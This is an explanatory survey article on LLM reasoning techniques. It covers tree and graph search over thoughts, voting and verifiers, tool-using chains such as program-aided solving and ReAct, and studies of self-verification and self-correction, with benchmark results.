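A vote compares chains only when they are finished, which can be too late. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step. Their method compares partial solutions instead. A program stores these as a branching tree and calls the model both to extend them and to judge them. For the Game of 24 it works like this:

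1. Propose: the model lists possible next steps for each stored partial solution. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one proposal is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. Evaluate: the model rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rates each proposal three times.
3. Keep: the program keeps the five best partial solutions and drops the rest.
4. Repeat: after two more rounds, the example continues with 10 − 4 = 6 and ends with 4 × 6 = 24.

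This version extends several partial solutions at once and never backtracks. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version that follows the most promising solution until the model judges that a remaining clue has become impossible, then goes back one word and tries the next candidate. The backtracking version got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought. Without backtracking, it got 20%. The model sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare.

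The results for GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| One chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0 |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree, keeping one partial solution | 45 |
| Tree, keeping five | 74 |

Voting is a weak baseline here, because a program can check an equation instantly and pick out any correct chain. With that check, 100 chains solve 49% of the puzzles. They cost $0.47 per puzzle at 2023 prices, compared with $0.74 for the full tree search. Both methods therefore cost about a dollar per solved puzzle, but the tree search solves more puzzles.

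The benefit was much smaller on ordinary tests. A simple tree search raised GPT-4 from 86% to 90% on a sample of GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. The benefit also depended on the model, and with GPT-3.5, tree search solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles. The quality of the proposed steps mattered more than the quality of the judgements. Tree search solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, and 31% when the roles were reversed.

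### Graph of Thoughts

In tree search, branches never rejoin. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) added operations that merge several thoughts into one or send a thought back for improvement. Its main example is sorting a long list of digits. The model splits the list, sorts the parts separately and merges them, while the program scores the attempts and keeps the best. On lists of 128 digits, GPT-3.5's median number of errors was about 62% lower than with tree search, and the cost was more than 31% lower. On lists of 32 digits, the method did hardly any better than one of the two tree searches tested.

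The user has to lay out the sequence of operations in advance, so the method depends on the user knowing how to divide the task. Besta and colleagues attribute the gain to dividing the task into parts that the model can handle. Least-to-most prompting uses the same idea, solving a series of easier subproblems.

### Comparisons with the same number of tokens

All these methods produce more text than a single chain, and more text often raises accuracy by itself. A fair test compares each method with a vote over as many chains as can be generated with the same number of tokens. Wang, Jain and colleagues made this comparison in *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) for a range of methods, including debates between copies of a model and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its mistakes and tries again. They found that voting usually matched or beat these methods.

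Tree of Thoughts was an exception, but only with a strong model. On the Game of 24, it beat voting by a wide margin when both used GPT-4, but clearly lost when both used GPT-3.5. Wang, Jain and colleagues also found that a cheaper judge worked nearly as well. Tree of Thoughts solved 76% of the 100 puzzles for $159.87 with GPT-4 as both generator and judge, and 72% for $33.53 with GPT-3.5 as the judge instead.

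Their study used only 100 questions per test set and no significance tests. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison more carefully with small Qwen2.5 models. In 36 comparisons with equal token use, no method was reliably better than voting. The other method was reliably worse in ten comparisons, although only two of these differences remained significant under the strictest statistical correction. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own output.

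One experiment isolates the effect of that judgement. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then picked the best. Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight, in percent correct:

| Model size | Test | Model's choice | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion | GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
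| 3 billion | MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so these results are weak evidence of how well a leading model would choose.

### Many chains or one long one?

A vote adds no serial computation, because no chain can build on the results of another. It therefore can't replace written steps in tasks with many dependent operations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on such tasks, a vote over Gemma 3's direct answers did much worse than chain of thought with the same number of tokens. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems about connections in networks where it can take exponentially many short chains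 to match one long chain.

The evidence is mixed on how best to use tokens left over after a chain reaches an answer. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that parallel chains were around 22% more accurate than a single chain made to continue. *The Sequential Edge* (2025), which let each attempt build on the previous ones, found sequential reasoning more accurate than parallel chains in 43 of 45 comparisons. On the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones. The two studies used different kinds of sequential reasoning, and correcting an earlier attempt may be more useful than prolonging it. Chain length could matter too, since a chain that runs out of tokens before it finishes can't contribute a useful answer to the vote.

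Voting also wastes tokens on chains that can no longer change the result. In *Parallel-Probe* (2026), the leading answer typically stopped changing when the longest chain was about 31% complete.

### Choosing with a trained verifier

Voting uses only the final answer from each chain. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, instead trained a verifier to score whole solutions. The GSM8K record that PaLM narrowly beat in 2022 used this method. As *V-STaR* (2024) explains, the training data consist of many sampled solutions to each problem, each labeled right or wrong. The verifier learns to predict the label. For a new problem, the system generates many solutions and keeps the one with the highest score.

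Scores can also be used to weight a vote, so that each answer gets the sum of its chains' scores. *Inference Scaling Laws* proves that a weighted vote has a higher accuracy limit than a plain vote if the scores are better than random, and weighted votes consistently did better in its experiments. Althoubi's weights brought no such gain, but most of them were simple signals from the model's own output. The gain probably depends on training the scorer, a conclusion Mirzaei also draws from earlier work in which a trained verifier beat voting at 7 billion parameters.

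The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), which checks the steps of a proof, generated about 45,000 tokens per problem, as many as eight or nine ordinary chains. Across three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were right (88%). Accepting an answer only when eight chains all agreed gave 29 right answers out of 35 (83%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

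The largest gains come when a program can test the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. Without automatic checks, choosing an answer by voting or learned scores stopped improving results after several hundred samples, although the chance that at least one sample was right kept growing.

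A model can also read all the chains and write a new answer. In *HeavySkill* (2026), this second pass beat plain voting and sometimes recovered a correct answer that only a minority of the chains had reached. *ParaThinker* (2025) trained models to combine parallel chains, which raised average accuracy by 4.3% over voting for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.0% for one with 7 billion.

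### Parallel chains in Google's Deep Think

Google built a similar approach into Deep Think, a slower mode of its Gemini models. According to InfoQ (2025), the mode generates several solutions in parallel and revises or combines them while it works. Google also used reinforcement learning to train the model to use these longer reasoning paths.

In February 2026, Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Deep Think scored 48.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google had credited parallel reasoning for the high scores of an earlier version of Deep Think. But the two systems compared here were different versions and used different amounts of compute, so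 the scores don't show how much parallel chains contributed.

More computation raised Deep Think's score on olympiad-level proofs to as much as 90%. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that Aletheia, its mathematics agent, reasoned better with less computation.

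## What are chain-of-X methods?

Chain-of-X methods keep the step-by-step sequence of CoT prompting but fill it with other things, such as answered subproblems, lines of code, tables or search results. They help most when they supply something that ordinary written steps lack, usually exact calculation or facts the model doesn't know. The name covers very different methods, and current AI agents combine several of them in a single run.

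### Four kinds of node

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of these methods, define them by the form

(input, X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, output).

Each X is a node, and n is the length of the chain. The nodes either build up the solution piece by piece or refine an output that already exists. In CoT, every node is a thought. The survey distinguishes four kinds of node:

- Intermediates are pieces of work on the problem, such as subproblems, lines of code or recalled facts.
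- Augmentation adds further material, such as search results, tool outputs, instructions or records of past events.
- Feedback is criticism of an earlier output, from the same model or from another source.
- Models are the nodes when several models work in turn, each building on the result of the one before.

### Solving easier problems first

Models often fail on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by having the model first break the problem into easier subproblems, then solve them in order. The prompt for each subproblem includes the earlier ones and their answers.

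One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model first solves the shorter list "think, machine" and gets "ke". It then solves the full list by adding the "g" from "learning" to get "keg". Even with 12 words, each new subproblem adds only one letter to an answer already in the prompt.

These are the results for a version of Codex, in percent:

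| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K | 60.9 | 62.4 |

In SCAN, the model translates commands into actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump and three looks. The least-to-most prompt contained eight extra exemplars that showed how to split a command, so the model had more to learn from than with CoT. On the last-letter task, CoT still trailed least-to-most prompting when given eight exemplars instead of two, with its accuracy on 12-word lists rising only to 38.4%. Most of the remaining errors with least-to-most prompting were copying errors, such as joining "dte" and "w" to get "dte".

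The gain on GSM8K was small because a word problem is much harder to split than a list. Least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with five or more steps, but lowered it from 76.7% to 74.5% on problems with two. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had missed if a person broke the problem down for it. Sprague and colleagues found that a plan adds little when the model can't write out the calculation. Once it can, much of the remaining difficulty seems to be choosing the right steps.

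A method for breaking down problems in one subject also tends not to work in others. Examples of how to break down arithmetic problems don't teach a model to break down "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented.

### Leaving the calculation to Python

Least-to-most prompting still relies on the model's own arithmetic. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had the model write a Python program instead and let an interpreter run it, a method called program-aided solving. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, a short program like this one finds what she has left:

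```
cash = 23
cost = 5 * 3
answer = cash - cost
```

The model never writes the answer, 8. Python calculates it.

With Codex, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% with CoT to 72.0%. The gain was much larger on GSM8K-Hard, where accuracy rose from 23.1% to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues made this dataset by replacing one number in each GSM8K problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. They compared the model's reasoning on the small-number and large-number versions of 25 problems and found it nearly identical in 16, so most of the errors seem to have been in the arithmetic.

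Voting over 40 samples narrowed the gap on ordinary GSM8K, with CoT scoring 78.0% and programs 80.4%. This is consistent with some of CoT's errors being random slips that differed from chain to chain.

Gao and colleagues also had Codex write a program and then give the answer without running the code. Codex solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, 3.5 percentage points more than when it answered directly. The program contained no intermediate results, so the model still had to do the whole calculation at once.

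Program-aided solving still depends on how well the model understands the problem. When the exemplars used meaningless variable names such as "a" and "b" and had no comments, accuracy on word problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for CoT in the same test. Variable names make no difference to Python, but meaningful names probably help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

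### Code that Python can't run

Some steps are easy to name but almost impossible to program, such as deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write such a step as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Python tries to run the program line by line. When a line causes an error, the software gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the variables' current values. The model predicts the values the line would produce, and Python continues from there.

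In one of the paper's examples, someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and the question is how many fruits there are. The program begins with the orange:

| Step in the program | Who carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store each item with its number | Python | orange 1, violin 1, peaches 2, … |
| Set the count to zero | Python | 0 |
| Check whether an orange is a fruit | Model | True |
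| Add the number of oranges | Python | 1 |
| Repeat the last two steps for the other items | Both | 7 |

Li and colleagues tested the method on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with a later version of GPT-3. The average scores, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55 |
| Chain of thought | 72 |
| Program, run only by Python | 48 |
| Program, with the model giving only the final answer | 57 |
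| Program, with the model also writing the variables as they change | 63 |
| Chain of Code | 84 |

Python alone scored low because every program it couldn't run counted as a failure. The model did better when it wrote out the variables' values as they changed. The test with Codex did not include these intermediate results.

Having both Python and the model available mattered more than switching between them line by line. A simpler version tried to run the whole program in Python and, if that failed, had the model simulate all of it. It scored 80% or 82%, depending on whether the model wrote out the variables.

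The 12-point gain over CoT came mainly from algorithmic tasks. On tasks that mostly required understanding language, the two methods did about equally well. The gain also shrank when the exemplars came from other tasks. Chain of Code then scored 61% and CoT 55%, and a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code scored 47% with either method.

### Changing a table step by step

*Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used tables as the nodes. The model chooses one of five operations: adding a column, selecting rows, selecting columns, grouping equal entries and counting them, or sorting. It then fills in the details, such as which column to group by. A program applies the operation, and the model receives the new table before it chooses the next operation. When it chooses no further operation, it answers from the final table.

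One of the paper's examples asks which country had the most riders among the top finishers in a cycle race. The original table gives each rider's country only in brackets after the name, so the first operation adds a country column. For the first five riders, the result is:

| Rank | Cyclist | Team | Country (added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alejandro Valverde (ESP) | Caisse d'Epargne | ESP |
| 2 | Alexandr Kolobnev (RUS) | Team CSC Saxo Bank | RUS |
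| 3 | Davide Rebellin (ITA) | Gerolsteiner | ITA |
| 4 | Paolo Bettini (ITA) | Quick Step | ITA |
| 5 | Franco Pellizotti (ITA) | Liquigas | ITA |

The second operation keeps only the new column:

| Country |
|---|
| ESP |
| RUS |
| ITA |
| ITA |
| ITA |

The third groups equal entries and counts them:

| Country | Count |
|---|---|
| ITA | 3 |
| ESP | 1 |
| RUS | 1 |

The model can now read off the answer, Italy. It wrote the entries in the country column itself, while the program did the counting.

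On WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, PaLM 2 scored 60.4% with CoT and 67.3% with Chain-of-Table. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also gained between six and seven points. Exact execution alone was not enough, since PaLM 2 scored only 52.4% when it wrote a single database query for the original table. Removing the grouping operation lowered Chain-of-Table's score by 5.4 points, more than removing any other operation.

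Chain-of-Table calls the model up to 25 times per question, while the CoT baseline used a single chain. Wang and colleagues note that two rival table methods need 50 and 100 samples, but they did not compare their method with a vote over 25 ordinary chains, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

### Thought, action and observation

None of these methods gives the model facts that are missing from both its training and the prompt. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model look things up while it reasons. The model writes a thought and then an action. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text as an observation, which the model reads before writing its next thought.

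For questions of fact, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and get the first five sentences, look up the next sentence on the page that contained a given word, or finish with an answer. To find the climate of France's capital, it might first write that it needs the capital's name. It could then open the page on France, look up "capital" and read that the capital is Paris. Next, it would write that it needs the page on Paris and open it.

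Yao and colleagues describe this as a larger choice of actions. If A is the set of actions that affect the outside world and L is the set of all possible texts, the model chooses its next move from

Â = A ∪ L.

A thought â_t from L only adds text to the context c_t at step t, so the new context is c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t). An action from A also returns an observation, which can contain information the model didn't have.

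They tested PaLM with 540 billion parameters on HotpotQA and on FEVER, where the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The results, in percent:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then a vote if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
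| Vote, then ReAct if fewer than half the chains agree | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat CoT on FEVER but was slightly worse on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the CoT failures and none of the ReAct failures. But reasoning errors caused 47% of the ReAct failures, including some where the model kept repeating the same thought and action, compared with 16% of the CoT failures. In another 23% of the ReAct failures, the search returned nothing useful, and the model often had trouble recovering. Combining ReAct with a vote worked best because the model could use either its own knowledge or Wikipedia.

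Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on tasks that require a series of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it beat earlier trained systems by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether mixing thoughts with actions was the reason. It found that success in ALFWorld depended mainly on how closely the exemplars resembled the test task, and that small changes to the exemplars, such as synonyms, could lower performance. Stechly and colleagues found a similar dependence on exemplars in Blocksworld. This criticism concerns planning and doesn't apply to the benefit of looking up a missing fact.

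### Follow-up questions

A language model may answer two questions correctly but fail a question that combines them. For example, it may correctly say who wrote a book and when that author was born, but give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) credits Press and colleagues with documenting this "compositionality gap" in GPT-3, and confirms it in newer models. It defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model gets both separate steps right but the combined question wrong.

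Press and colleagues developed Self-Ask to narrow this gap. According to Xia and colleagues, the model writes follow-up questions and answers them with the help of Google before giving its final answer. The questions can help even when the model can answer them correctly on its own, and it needs the search only for facts it lacks or gets wrong. Xia and colleagues write that ReAct, unlike Self-Ask, lets the model decide when to search.

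*Chain-of-Knowledge* (2023) first checks whether the model needs help. The model writes several chains, and if most give the same answer, the method keeps that answer. Otherwise, it corrects the reasoning one step at a time using text, tables or Wikidata, a public database of facts. It can query these sources in ordinary language or in a database language. The paper reports consistent gains on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

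Another 2023 method, by Jianing Wang and colleagues, is also called Chain-of-Knowledge, but it has the model write down the facts that support each step from memory. This can make the reasoning easier to check, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Xia and colleagues class this method as a chain of intermediates and the other one as augmentation. The name "Chain-of-Action" also covers two methods, one for operating apps and websites and one for answering questions.

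### When the model asks the wrong question

A search usually can't correct a wrong question, even though it can correct a wrong fact. Suppose a model has to describe the climate of Australia's capital and generates the sub-question "What is the climate of Sydney?" The search returns accurate information about Sydney, and nothing in it reveals that the capital is Canberra. If the next sub-question is how much rain falls there in July, the model will look that up for Sydney too, and its conclusion will describe the wrong city even though each answer was correct.

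Xia and colleagues identify this as a weakness of methods that insert each search result directly into the chain. The model works on one sub-question at a time, so a misleading sub-question affects everything after it. They describe two ways to reduce the problem. The retrieval-based Chain-of-Knowledge corrects its reasoning as it goes and adds only results it has verified. Chain-of-Query, by Xu and colleagues, can return to an earlier search and change direction. In the Sydney example, the facts are all true, so the check has to compare the sub-question with the original question.

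### Looking more closely at a picture

Visual chains use parts or descriptions of a picture as nodes. Xia and colleagues describe Chain-of-Spot, which has a model focus on the relevant region of a picture before it answers a question. If the question is about a small sign in a street scene, for example, the model first finds the sign and then uses the details in that area.

CCoT, another method in their survey, has the model describe the picture as a scene graph, which lists the objects and how they relate. The model then uses this description to answer. The graph can help the model keep track of what it has seen, but any object the model overlooked will be missing from the graph. A closer look at the right region could reveal that object.

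### Serial computation, exact execution or new information?

It is easier to predict where these methods will help by looking at what they add than by looking at the kind of node:

| Method | Node | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting | Answered subproblem | Serial computation |
| Program-aided solving | Line of code | Exact execution |
| Chain of Code | Line of code and its result | Exact execution, plus serial computation by the model |
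| Chain-of-Table | Changed table | Exact execution |
| ReAct | Thought, action and observation | New information |
| Self-Ask | Follow-up question and answer | Serial computation and new information |
| Chain-of-Knowledge with retrieval | Corrected step | New information |
| Chain-of-Knowledge from memory | Recalled fact | Serial computation |
| Chain-of-Spot | Region of a picture | New visual detail |

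CoT already allows serial computation. Least-to-most prompting gets the model to do more of it, in smaller and more regular steps, which helps when a problem is easy to divide. Executing calculations exactly helps most when the model can set them up but not carry them out reliably, as on GSM8K-Hard. New information helps when the model's knowledge is missing or wrong, although a poor search can distract the model.

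Xia and colleagues' categories partly hide these similarities. They class Chain of Code as a chain of intermediates but put methods that call other tools under augmentation, even though a Python interpreter is also a tool.

### What today's agents have absorbed

ReAct's loop of reasoning, acting and observing has become the standard design for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on the results. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. The harness repeats the loop until the task is finished. The book also includes writing and running code, Self-Ask, and retrieval from tables and graphs among the methods an agent can use. Engineers in other fields use the same loop. In industrial 3D printing, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for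 Additive Manufacturing* (2026) presents ReAct as a general way to combine reasoning with tool calls.

An early experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests why developers train models to use this loop. On HotpotQA, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct than with any of the other three prompting methods tested. After further training on 3,000 successful examples of each method, the models did best with ReAct. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct examples beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

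A general agent can also do much of what the specialised methods did. With a Python interpreter, for example, it can filter, group and sort a table without Chain-of-Table's fixed list of operations. The older methods still help show which part of such a system improves performance.

The label "chain-of-X" no longer marks a distinct class, and may never have. Xia and colleagues included methods whether or not they were called chains, and their definition fits almost any process in which a language model works through several stages. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by shape instead. It defines a thought as any meaningful step in solving a task, including a plan, a set of documents or a list of numbers. By that definition, most nodes in chain-of-X methods are thoughts. An agent's record of a single task may contain reasoning,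 code, error messages and search results, so there is often no single X to name it after.

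## Can a chain of checks or of several models correct errors?

A chain of checks can correct errors when the check adds something the first answer lacked, such as a fact the model can recall but didn't use, a rule to test the answer against, or the output of a program or database. Without such an addition, a model that rechecks its answer often repeats its mistake, and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Adding more copies of the same model makes little difference.

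### How errors add up

If each of 50 steps is right 98% of the time and nothing repairs a wrong one, the whole chain is right 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A check that repairs half of the wrong steps raises the accuracy of each step to 99% and that of the chain to 61%. But if the check also spoils 1% of the correct steps, accuracy falls back to about 98% per step and 37% for the chain. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so even rare false alarms can cancel the benefit.

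The figure of 36% also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Actual errors cluster, because some problems are harder than others. If steps are right 99.9% of the time in half the chains and 96.1% of the time in the other half, the average is still 98%, but 54% of the chains contain no error. One error can also cause the next, because each step builds on the text before it. The literature review in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes models that could not recover after a wrong step in a proof.

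### Chain-of-Verification

A model that rereads its own mistake is not an independent judge of it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to make the check more independent while still using a single model and no outside tools. Their method has four steps:

1. Draft: the model answers the question.
2. Plan: it writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
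3. Answer: it answers those questions.
4. Revise: it writes a final answer based on the draft and the results of the checks.

In one example, ChatGPT had to name politicians born in New York, and its draft included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then answered a separate question about each person's birthplace, giving Chicago, Queens and Boston. In the final list, it kept Trump and dropped the other two.

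The versions of the method differ in what the model's prompt includes during the third step. The joint version uses one prompt for planning and answering, which still includes the draft. The two-step version gives the model the list of questions without the draft. The factored version puts each question in its own prompt, without the draft or the other questions and answers.

These versions were tested with Llama 65B on 56 questions built from Wikidata, each asking for people of a given profession born in a given city. Precision is the share of listed names that are right, and the last two columns give the average number of names per question.

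| Method | Precision | Right names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Hiding the draft helps because a language model continues the text it is given. If the draft says that Clinton was born in New York, "New York" becomes a more likely answer to the question of where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tended to repeat their own false statements when those statements were in the context. On a harder set of lists, precision was 0.12 for the draft and 0.15 for the joint version, which shows the draft. It was 0.21 for the two-step version and 0.22 for the factored version, which both hide it.

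The method also depends on the model answering separate questions more accurately than it writes its draft. About 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. This is probably because text about a person usually gives the birthplace, while few texts list the politicians born in a particular city. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions on the harder lists, with a precision of 0.22 compared with 0.19. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement whether or not it was true.

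On the Wikidata lists, Chain-of-Verification mostly removed names. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, which is more than the "relatively small reduction" the paper describes. By contrast, on 418 questions with several short answers each, the factored version raised both precision (from 0.40 to 0.50) and the share of correct answers found (from 0.38 to 0.46). For biographies, a version that also compared each answer with the draft raised the share of supported statements from 55.9% to 71.4%. The biographies shrank from 16.6 statements to 12.3, but the number of supported statements fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

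Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the lists worse. With Llama 2 70B, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered precision on Wikidata from 0.12 to 0.08. The model named slightly more people correctly (0.75 per question instead of 0.55) but more than twice as many wrongly (8.92 instead of 3.93). The extra text gave the model more room to add names but included no check of them.

### Criticising a whole draft

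In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then revises it, repeating the last two steps up to four times. Examples in the prompt show it how to write feedback that names a specific problem and a way to fix it. For instance, if the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback identifies the loop as slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2.

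Some of the results for GPT-4, in percent:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue (comparisons won) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Text that uses a long list of concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue scores come from comparing the two versions, so two equally good versions would score 50% each. The gains were large on tasks where what is missing is visible in the draft, and close to zero in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its mathematical solutions. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points.

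*Chain-of-Density* applies a similar loop to summaries. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, had GPT-4 write a vague summary of a news article and then rewrite it four times. Each time, GPT-4 had to find one to three people, places or other specific details missing from the summary and add them without making it longer. The number of these details per token rose from 0.089 in the first version to 0.167 in the fifth, compared with 0.151 in summaries written by people.

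More rounds did not always produce a better version. For each of 100 articles, the paper's first four authors picked their favourite version. The median choice was the third version and the most popular was the second, although the four often disagreed. Later versions packed in so many details that they became harder to read. The model can find a missing detail fairly easily by comparing its version with the article in the prompt, but it has no such text to help it find a wrong step in a calculation.

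### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that models could not do this without outside information. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems and then answer again, for up to two rounds. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | Test | First answer | One review | Two reviews |
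|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Being asked to revise also signals that the current answer is wrong, which leaves fewer options on a multiple-choice test. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but the rule can't be applied to questions whose answers aren't already known.

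Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the review prompt, because asking a model to find problems pushes it to find some. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.5% when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain. Still, none of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy.

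Huang and colleagues also objected to one of the Self-Refine results. In the task with a long list of concepts, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them, but the feedback step checked whether it had. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain, from 44% to 67%, therefore came at least partly from feedback that supplied a requirement the first prompt should have stated clearly.

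### Finding an error and fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, a 2023 paper, reports that models have difficulty finding reasoning errors but can correct them when given their location.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Of its own wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% as wrong and corrected 27% without help. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but corrected 29%, so a model can fix an error by solving the problem again without noticing what was wrong. Because the tests used only wrong solutions, they don't measure how often the models would have rejected a right one, and a model that called every solution wrong would have got a perfect score for detection.

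DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer errors, but that a larger share of them come from misunderstanding the problem or from faulty logic, which are harder to repair than slips in arithmetic. This is plausible, but DeepSeek corrected five of only 30 errors, too few to establish a difference from the other models. The models also guessed where their errors were, and those guesses roughly halved the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude. This doesn't contradict the 2023 reply, which assumed that the error location was correct.

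Whether self-correction helps depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every statement in a list is true. For example, the list might be "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C". If all three variables are true, the third statement fails, but changing B to false makes all three statements true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

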